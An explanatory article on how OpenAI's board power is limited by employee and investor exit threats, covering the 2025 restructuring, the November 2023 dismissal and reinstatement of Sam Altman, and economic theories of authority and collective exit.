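# How employee and investor exit threats limit the OpenAI board's power

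## Who controls OpenAI on paper

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, raises money from investors and pays its staff partly in equity, as other large technology companies do. Unlike them, it answers to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses the company's directors and can dismiss them. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

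Formal control is the legal right to decide, such as the right to appoint and remove directors or dismiss a chief executive. Effective control is the ability to make a decision that lasts, given how others can respond. The board had formal control of OpenAI throughout that week, but it turned out not to have effective control over who should run the company. The legal documents determine only who has formal control, and OpenAI has rewritten most of them since.

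### The structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) stresses that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits humanity. Building AGI is not itself the purpose. Not For Private Gain is a group of lawyers, nonprofit advocates and former OpenAI employees who campaigned against the company's later restructuring. They did much of the close public reading of OpenAI's corporate documents.

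Training large AI models is expensive, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell to raise the money. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes the result as a hybrid, "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI never fully disclosed the caps.

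The nonprofit's board controlled both. Not For Private Gain says the board had full management control over the subsidiary, meaning that it directed the business itself rather than only choosing the people who would. The subsidiary had no board of its own with duties to shareholders. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the charitable mission, which took priority over profit in every kind of decision. OpenAI had also reserved for the nonprofit the right to govern any AGI the company built.

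Investors, including Microsoft, had no seat on the board. Microsoft was by far the largest investor, and its rights over OpenAI came from its contracts. The nonprofit controlled the company even though it owned little of it. Reporting from November 2023 put its stake at about 2%, in addition to its claim on profits above the cap. Investors who objected to a board decision could complain, sue or stop funding the company, but they could not outvote the board.

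### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and agreed not to object only if it met certain conditions. The version that took effect on October 28, 2025 kept the nonprofit in control but changed the form of that control.

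The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company is for-profit and has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must also advance a stated public mission. Group has the same mission as the Foundation, but the mission no longer takes priority over profit in every decision. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Group's directors must put the mission first in safety and security decisions and may weigh it against shareholders' interests in all others. The restructuring also removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's special claim to govern AGI.

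The Foundation's remaining control depends on the Class N shares, a separate class of stock that only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the rights that come with them. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board has the sole power to appoint Group's directors and can also remove them. Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, change the mission, issue more Class N shares or, outside certain acquisitions, create any other stock with a vote on the election of directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and it must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to weaken them.

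The Foundation's control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) warns future shareholders that the Foundation could sell its entire economic stake and still control the board. Bracy belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, but this reading of the documents is right, because the memorandum ties control only to the Class N shares.

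The Foundation alone can appoint Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them with other shareholders. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, reporting the Delaware attorney general's announcement, says the Foundation has the sole power to do both. The California text uses the word "sole" only for appointment, and Not For Private Gain found the reason in Group's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

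That gives investors only a weak way to fight back. If each ordinary share carries one vote, then at the stakes of October 2025, shareholders acting against the Foundation's wishes would have needed the votes of about 90% of all the shares the Foundation did not own. They could not have reached that share without Microsoft. If they had succeeded, the Foundation would have lost two of Group's seven directors that year, and it would then have named their replacements, since nobody else can.

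In 2023, the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive with one vote. Now the decision belongs first to Group's board, as it would in any company, and if Group's directors refused, the Foundation's board could replace them with others who would agree. The two boards have nearly the same members, so this extra step matters less than it seems to. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation had eight directors when the deal closed, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends Group's meetings without a vote. Two more people had joined both boards by September 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board that month but is only an observer on Group's, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

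Critics see the overlap as the weak point of the design. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors come to feel loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Elon Musk. It suggests that in that case, the rights would mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Class N stock makes the directors very hard to vote out, whatever their loyalties, but it doesn't stop employees from leaving.

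### Who owns the company

All of Group's shareholders, including the Foundation, now own ordinary stock that rises and falls with the company's value. OpenAI says that at closing the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%. It valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to further shares if Group's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's rights to further shares, presumably this warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

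These percentages have since shrunk because OpenAI has sold new shares. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, making the company worth $852 billion with the new money included. Anyone who bought nothing in the round therefore kept about 86% of their former percentage. The right-hand column below applies this reduction to every holder.

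| Holder | Share at closing, October 2025 | Estimate after the round of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 22% |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | about 23%, plus anything it bought |
| Staff and other earlier investors | 47% | about 40%, plus anything they bought |
| Shares sold in the round | none | about 14% |

The estimate ignores stock that OpenAI issued for other reasons, such as pay and acquisitions, so the true figures for existing holders may be a little lower. For the Foundation, the estimate of 22% of $852 billion, or about $190 billion, is consistent with the only later figure available. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued its stake in September at close to $200 billion. In November 2026 another round was under way, in which investors had sent $11 billion and might add up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T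 valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At a $1.25 trillion valuation, the full $20 billion would reduce the Foundation's share by less than half a percentage point.

Dilution of this kind does not affect the Class N rights. It slightly weakens the Foundation's position in a shareholder vote to remove directors, because the other holders would now need about 86% of the shares the Foundation does not own, which is down from 90% but still hard to reach.

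The larger change since 2023 is that the nonprofit has much more money at stake. The board used to control the company through a 2% stake and a distant claim on profits above the investors' caps, so it could treat a fall in OpenAI's value as mostly other people's loss. The Foundation now bears more than a fifth of any such fall. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented this as a strength because the better the company does, the more the Foundation can spend on its philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against the risks of AI. Not For Private Gain warns that the same incentive, and the warrant in particular, could tempt the Foundation to favor speed where caution would serve the public better. A decision that drove away staff or investors would now cost the Foundation a good deal of its own money.

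The form in which staff and investors hold their interests affects what they give up by leaving. Before the restructuring, employees held profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits rather than shares. Equity granted to an employee becomes the employee's own on a schedule, called vesting. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so an employee who wants cash generally has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff can sell equity to investors. Investors sometimes provide the money they have promised in instalments, called tranches, which are often paid only if a condition is met.

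### The planned stock market listing

A public listing would let the public buy OpenAI's shares and give staff a market to sell them in. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document that American regulators review before a company can offer shares to the public. OpenAI had not settled on a date and said the listing might take a while because some of what it wanted to do would likely be easier as a private company.

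In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that a researcher had just resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" this would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". By November, according to Deutscher, OpenAI planned to list sometime in 2027. At the start of December 2026 it is still private.

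Outsiders cannot yet be certain how a listing would affect the Foundation's rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will remain in force afterward. The memorandum with the California Attorney General has no clause that ends them when the company goes public, but it allows the Foundation's board to consent to changes after giving notice. A board that wanted a smoother sale might come under pressure to consent. Bracy's coalition wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the listing until OpenAI explains these risks to buyers.

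For now, the Foundation's legal position is strong. It alone appoints the company's directors, and the other shareholders have almost no prospect of overruling it by a vote. But these rights don't bind the researchers, investors and computer suppliers the board depends on, who can mostly take their labor, money or machines elsewhere.

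## How the board's November 2023 decision was reversed

Most of the detailed evidence about those five days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded the company and gave it about $38 million in its early years, argued that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. Most of the main participants had to testify under oath, and their texts and emails became public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and describes them as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support its claims. Because one of those claims was that Microsoft had too much power over OpenAI, the selection probably makes Microsoft look more important than a full record would.

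The witnesses had interests in the outcome. Microsoft was a defendant, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who wrote up the case against Altman, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. The trial did not decide whose account was right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had brought his claims after the statute of limitations expired (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026).

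### The vote and the first resignations

OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, company president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three outside directors who did not work at the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that on Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving themselves as its only members.

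Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

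Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a deposition in which McCauley confirmed six incidents that led to Altman's dismissal. For example, Altman had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT, and she believed he had misreported the legal department's view on whether a new model needed a safety review. The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it mentioned none of these incidents.

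The directors gave almost nobody time to prepare. They told Murati on Thursday night that they were firing Altman. She called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Sutskever told Altman on a video call at noon on Friday, according to Brockman's account in Fortune (2023). The staff met two hours later. Brockman had resigned by that night, as had Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

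These first resignations came before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They also surprised Sutskever, who testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### Microsoft's subsidiary and the board's search for a successor

Early on Saturday, November 18, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Nadella sent Altman a message in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company could fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk", so when he bargained with the board on Sunday, he knew he had somewhere else to take his staff.

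The directors were also looking for alternatives, and that weekend they discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and putting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He recalled Anthropic's leaders telling the board on a call that they were excited but saw practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever opposed a merger, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) quotes Toner calling a merger worth considering "among our set of difficult options".

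Sutskever could not say what the obstacles were, but Microsoft may have been one of them. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from 2019 gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger, and a Microsoft executive testified that these rights also covered the 2025 restructuring. The board could dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft, but it probably would have needed Microsoft's approval to merge the business with a competitor.

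OpenAI's executives also met the directors and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, though her wording was even more direct.

By Sunday evening the talks were about who would sit on the board if Altman came back. D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a new line-up. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected it and wanted to start preparing for "plan b". Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts in the 14 hours to Monday morning. By then Murati openly supported Altman and, as interim chief executive, had rehired him. She reported that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and were still convinced that he could not run the company.

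That night the board announced that it stood by its decision, and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new AI team. In his deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join a competitor.

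### The staff letter

On Monday, November 20, employees sent the directors a letter, the main passage of which Zahn (2023) quotes in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", where Microsoft had assured them that there were positions for everyone. They then wrote, more firmly, that they would do this "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. They also wanted Altman back.

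Zahn reported nearly 600 signatures that day, and the count later passed 750, according to Field. OpenAI had about 770 staff, so the share who had signed rose from a little over three-quarters to about 97%.

Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it, joining the call for the whole board, himself included, to resign. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Murati texted Scott early on Monday that they were "close to having the board resign" and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason.

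Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it. In the overnight texts, he asked Murati, the first person to sign it, whether it was time to send it. Murati, who had just been talking to the directors, told him it "wouldn't matter" because they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. The exchange does not prove that Altman organized the letter.

Staff could also have gone to companies other than Microsoft. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She presumably meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started the AI company xAI. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, adds that Google's and Meta's leaders were calling Altman and Brockman. But those companies would have competed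 to hire people one by one, while Microsoft promised to take the whole staff and keep it under the same leaders. Microsoft also held extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so the team would not have had to start from nothing.

### What hiring everyone would have cost

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion. That was nearly twice the roughly $13 billion it had invested in OpenAI over four years. It averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although their actual holdings were very uneven.

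Accounts differ on what the money was for. GeekWire describes it as enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. In the underlying texts, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with him. Both Heath and The Information, which Siegler quotes, say that the $4 billion difference was Sutskever's vested equity. Adding his vested equity would have made no sense if the estimate had covered only unvested equity, so it probably covered employees' vested holdings as well.

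This affects how credible the threat was. People who leave a company normally keep their vested equity, so a new employer does not need to replace it. But the value of OpenAI employees' profit participation units depended on the business they were threatening to leave. If nearly everyone had left, the units might have been worth little, and a pending sale in which staff hoped to cash in some of their equity would probably have collapsed. By paying for vested equity, Microsoft would have protected employees from these losses.

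Few of the signatories could have known about the $25 billion, since it appeared in private texts that became public only in 2026. On Monday they had Microsoft's assurance of a job. By Tuesday, when Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who resigned, most of the staff had probably signed. The calculation is better evidence of how far Microsoft was prepared to go than of what employees expected to receive.

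Microsoft never had to pay, and the estimate may have been too low. Siegler points out that OpenAI's other investors might have demanded compensation or sued, which could have raised the cost well above $30 billion. Nadella still had a good reason to go through with the offer, because he was afraid of losing the team to Google or to a new company of Altman's. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI would also have been worth much less without OpenAI's researchers.

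### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should oversee OpenAI if he returned. When Altman asked whether one candidate was acceptable, Nadella replied "No". Scott responded to another candidate with a "strong no", then repeated it more emphatically.

The court first released the thread with names blacked out. A later version, which GeekWire described during the trial, showed that Scott had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed her and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years, and said he did so because of their ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

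Nadella said in his defense that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views. He testified that the board could have ignored them, GeekWire reports. Legally, it could have, and Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "too risky", yet Summers became a director. But the old board was negotiating with Altman, who was checking names with Microsoft before agreeing to them. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, but it was able to keep people off the charity's board because Altman's return depended partly on Microsoft's support.

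The deal reached that night made Altman chief executive again, under a three-person board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who now chairs it. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the dismissal.

The old board won some concessions in return for its agreement. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the staff letter had demanded that every director resign. Altman did not regain his seat until 2024, and he had to accept an investigation into the conduct that led to his dismissal, as Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Altman described the arrangement to Microsoft's executives as "bullshit but i want to save this".

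Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The directors therefore used their formal control to reverse their own decision and replace most of the board.

### Why the directors gave way

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission. It "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", in her words, and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

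What Toner had reportedly told the executives helps explain this. A director could reasonably believe that the company's collapse would serve its charitable purpose better than its survival under the wrong leader. But if the staff moved to Microsoft together, the same researchers would go on building the same technology under Altman, and no charity would have the power to dismiss him. Even if Toner was willing to let OpenAI fall apart, standing firm would no longer have stopped the work.

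Sutskever was less willing to accept the company's destruction. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would serve the mission, but that his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. He said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Piedmont Exedra reports that he called the reversal "a Hail Mary" at the trial.

He also had about $4 billion of vested equity at stake. He testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing it, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. His denial is believable because he had put that money at risk by helping to remove Altman, though he did so before he knew how the staff would react.

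Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted the team at Microsoft if it would not stay at OpenAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He presented the job offer as a response to a walkout that was already under way, while Toner testified that the offer made the walkout more likely. They can both be right, because employees were already threatening to leave by Friday night, and Microsoft's offer then made leaving much easier.

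The timing partly supports Toner. Over the weekend the directors had heard the threats and talked to Altman about coming back, but on Sunday night they still appointed Shear. Two days later they agreed to bring Altman back. Between those two decisions, Nadella publicly announced Microsoft's offer, the staff letter came out and Sutskever changed sides, all within a few hours. This sequence makes it likely that Microsoft's offer influenced the directors, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the letter and the loss of Sutskever.

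### Whether a better-prepared board could have held out

The board's own mistakes may also explain the reversal. The directors never gave staff a proper account of why they had dismissed Altman. Nadella could not get one either and called the episode "amateur city". On Sunday morning Scott was still emailing colleagues what he called Microsoft's "best understanding of what was going on" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). The staff letter complained about the process and the directors' competence. Employees might have been slower to sign it if they had known about the six incidents McCauley described.

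The directors may have had trouble publishing those reasons. Sutskever admitted that much of his memo was secondhand and that he had not checked it with the people it named. Field and Lopatto report from Toner's testimony that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or asked investors or customers for their views. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. If the directors had published a detailed statement, Altman could have disputed each incident, and they would have needed Murati, the source of many of the claims, to back them up.

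Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had helped to cause it. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and was reluctant to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati did not seem to realize that her own support would do much to legitimize it.

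In her deposition, Murati said the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She stood by her complaints about Altman's management but wanted him back.

Losing Mira Murati's support hurt the board because it had no other succession plan. It had chosen her as successor with less than a day's notice and had not secured her support. When she turned against the decision, the board replaced her with an outsider whom the staff did not know as a leader, and the employees' letter cited the board's decision to replace her as another grievance. A successor respected inside the company and ready to explain the dismissal might have persuaded many people to wait.

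Sutskever's defection hurt the board's legal position less than its standing with staff, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and the only remaining director who worked there. When he signed the employees' letter, staff learned that even the director who had written the case against Altman now thought the dismissal was a mistake.

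Better preparation would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but it is less clear that it would have saved the decision. Brockman and Pachocki resigned within hours, before the board had much chance to explain itself. Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons better than almost anyone and still changed sides. Microsoft would have wanted to keep Altman's team away from its competitors however well the board had argued its case. The board's errors help explain why nearly everyone signed, but the directors might also have reversed the decision to keep a much smaller group of senior researchers from moving to Microsoft.

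### How many would have left

Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have gone to Microsoft. The letter's wording, "may choose to resign," committed them to very little. An employee could sign on Monday, see what the board did and come to work as usual on Wednesday. Signing also became easier as more people did it, and once most of the company and its most senior technical leaders had signed, an employee who held back would have stood out. The last 150 or so names are therefore weaker evidence of a wish to leave than the early ones.

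Signatories may have wanted different things. The letter called for Altman's return and threatened a move to Microsoft, so an employee who hoped to stay at OpenAI under him had as much reason to sign as one eager to follow him. Both counted equally in the total of 750, though they might have acted differently if the board had refused.

There are also reasons to think many employees would have left. Microsoft had guaranteed them jobs and on Tuesday promised to match their pay, and their managers were going. Once a large part of a team leaves, those who remain have less reason to stay, so a walkout that began with a few dozen researchers could have spread quickly. The directors had seen only a handful of resignations when they gave way on Tuesday night. They had no reliable way to tell whether holding out would lose them a few more people or nearly the whole company.

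## When a threat to leave limits a board

The staff letter that OpenAI's directors received in November 2023 was an exit threat, a signal that someone will withdraw labor, money or supply unless the board changes a decision. Boards can ignore many such threats, because a threat limits a board only when the withdrawal would do more damage than the directors will accept.

### Defining the limit

The board reaches the limit of its power when a decision it could lawfully make would cause departures that do more harm than it will accept. This limit varies with the decision, since staff who would leave if the board fired the chief executive might not leave if it changed auditors. It also varies with the directors, because two boards facing the same walkout may disagree about how bad it would be.

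If a board expects a plan to cause a ruinous walkout, it will usually drop the plan before outsiders hear of it, so this limit on its power is mostly invisible. The limit became visible at OpenAI because the directors misjudged how the staff would react.

Persuasion can also make a board reverse itself. If employees had shown the directors that Altman had reported the legal department's view accurately, and the directors had reinstated him for that reason, no threat would have been needed. A threat to leave limits the board only if the board would have kept its decision had the staff been unable to leave. Real disputes often combine persuasion and threats. OpenAI's staff letter, for example, criticized the directors' competence and threatened a walkout.

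A legal veto stops a decision whether or not anyone leaves. Microsoft apparently had one over mergers in 2023, but it had none over Altman's dismissal. An investor or employee can use a veto while giving up little, but carrying out a threat to leave means losing whatever the relationship was worth.

Some threats to leave are bluffs because leaving would hurt the people or firms making them. A threat is credible if those making it would rather leave than stay should the board ignore it. This depends on their outside option, which is what they would get by leaving. A bluff can also work, because directors can act only on what they believe, and those who believe a bluff give up a decision they could have kept. Outsiders can rarely tell afterward whether a successful threat was a bluff, since no one had to carry it out. The events of 2023 show where OpenAI's directors thought the limit of their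 power was, but they may have been wrong.

### Why the right to decide may not be enough

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from "real authority," effective control over decisions, and explains the gap between them by who knows more. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. A boss who finds out picks the project she prefers. A boss who learns nothing approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. Suppose the boss finds out 25% of the time and the subordinate 80%. The subordinate then effectively decides in 60% of cases (0.75 × 0.80), although the boss always has the right to overrule him.

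This describes ordinary board life well. Part-time directors depend on executives for information, and McCauley's complaint that Altman released ChatGPT without telling the board was about this kind of power. The model explains less about the reversal, because by then the directors had gathered their evidence and overruled management. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model, in which the boss never picks a project that the subordinate would expect to be worse off under. They note that quitting matters once the boss's preferred project could badly hurt the subordinate. They also quote an older definition, by the economist Herbert Simon, that fits November 2023 better. Under that definition, a boss has authority because the worker accepts it, and only over orders within the worker's "area of acceptance".

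Other economists begin with property. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) points out that nobody can buy or sell another person's skills, so people influence one another by controlling physical assets. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the right to keep others from using an asset. An owner can shut workers out of the machines or client lists that make their skills useful, which gives the workers a reason to please the owner.

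In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning to prepare a cuisine that a rich customer values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the customer's agreement, and the three split the 240 equally. The chef's share is 80, which is less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef needs only the customer's agreement. The chef then gets 120 and has a reason to learn.

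The result depends on there being no other yachts nearby. OpenAI's board controlled the company that held the models, code and contracts, and could in principle have locked employees out. But Microsoft had extensive rights to the same technology and computers to run it on, so the staff had an alternative. By Hart and Moore's reasoning, a board in that position has little power over its employees, even if its legal rights are complete. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that their model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection matters for OpenAI because the rights belonged to a charity whose outside directors could not have done the research themselves.

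Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, ask where power comes from in a firm that has no unique assets to own. Their main case is the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994, American fund managers who controlled 30% of its shares led shareholders in voting down a generous option package for the chairman, Maurice Saatchi. Saatchi left, and several senior executives resigned (Zingales 2000, *In Search of New Foundations*). One executive's resignation letter read, "I am not leaving the company. The company has left me" (Chicago Booth, *The Governance of the New Enterprise*). The rival agency that Saatchi and the executives started soon captured some of the firm's most important accounts (Zingales 2000).

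The fund managers acted within their rights, but they lost a large part of the firm because clients and colleagues had built their work around Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales call talent like his a critical resource, and argue that whoever controls such a resource gains power over the people who have come to depend on it. Their theory implies that in a company made up mostly of skilled people, the legal owners are likely to lose a fight with the person the others have organized their work around.

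Owners can weaken the threat to leave if they start early. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) argues that deciding who gets access to critical resources can be a better source of power than owning them, partly because access gives people power only if they make the right investment in using it. Chicago Booth gives the example of a brokerage that hands a new broker some leads. The firm can reassign any leads he neglects. If he turns them into clients, he becomes valuable to the firm but also comes to rely on its analysts and systems. Rajan and Zingales therefore want directors to take an interest in who reports to whom and who sees which clients, long before any crisis. OpenAI's outside directors had few such ties to rely on when they fired Altman, and even the successor they chose wanted him back.

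In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman drew the now-standard distinction between exit, or withdrawing from an organization, and voice, or trying to improve it by speaking up. Exit is powerful, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They take complaints more seriously when people might leave, though actual departures can weaken voice by removing the most influential critics. This implies that complaints will carry unusual weight at a company whose employees can easily find other jobs, and that loyal employees will complain before they leave. OpenAI's staff had the benefit of exit without its drawbacks, since nearly all of them still worked there when the board gave way. Hirschman later acknowledged that his book had not fully explored how people come to act together.

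### When employees leave together

A simple model can show how one employee's choice depends on everyone else's. The figures in this model and in the model of the board that follows are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI.

Let V be what a job is worth to an employee if everybody stays, counting pay, equity and the satisfaction of the work. Let s be the share of the staff who leave. If the job loses value in proportion to the departures, staying pays V(1 − s). Let w be what the employee would get by leaving. The employee leaves when w is greater than V(1 − s), which is the same as

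s > 1 − w/V

The right-hand side is the tipping point. If the best job elsewhere is worth 0.3V, the tipping point is 70%, so in a company of 770 people an employee would stay until about 539 colleagues were leaving. If another company offers everyone 0.95V, the tipping point falls to 5%, or about 39 people.

The model has two stable outcomes. If nobody else leaves, staying is worth V, which is more than w, so everyone stays. If everybody else leaves, staying is worth nothing, so everyone leaves. Employees can therefore all leave if each expects the others to go, even when they would all be better off staying.

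This is why a public letter can matter even if signing it commits nobody to anything. Suppose 90% of the staff sign and a reader thinks only one signatory in ten means it. The reader then expects 9% of the staff to leave, which is far below a tipping point of 70% but above one of 5%. If staff have a job offer that nearly matches their current job, the tipping point can be low enough for even a doubtful letter to be dangerous.

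Rajan and Zingales describe a similar effect when a company gives shares to the people whose participation makes it valuable. Each has a reason to stay as long as the others seem likely to. They warn that this makes the firm fragile, because a single misstep can weaken the expectation that others will stay. The sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive could easily be such a misstep.

Some people will value a new job more if their colleagues come too, which lowers the tipping point. If leaving is worth 0.3V plus 0.5V times the share who leave, the tipping point falls from 70% to about 47%. An employer that hires a whole team can therefore be harder to resist than several employers making the same offers one by one.

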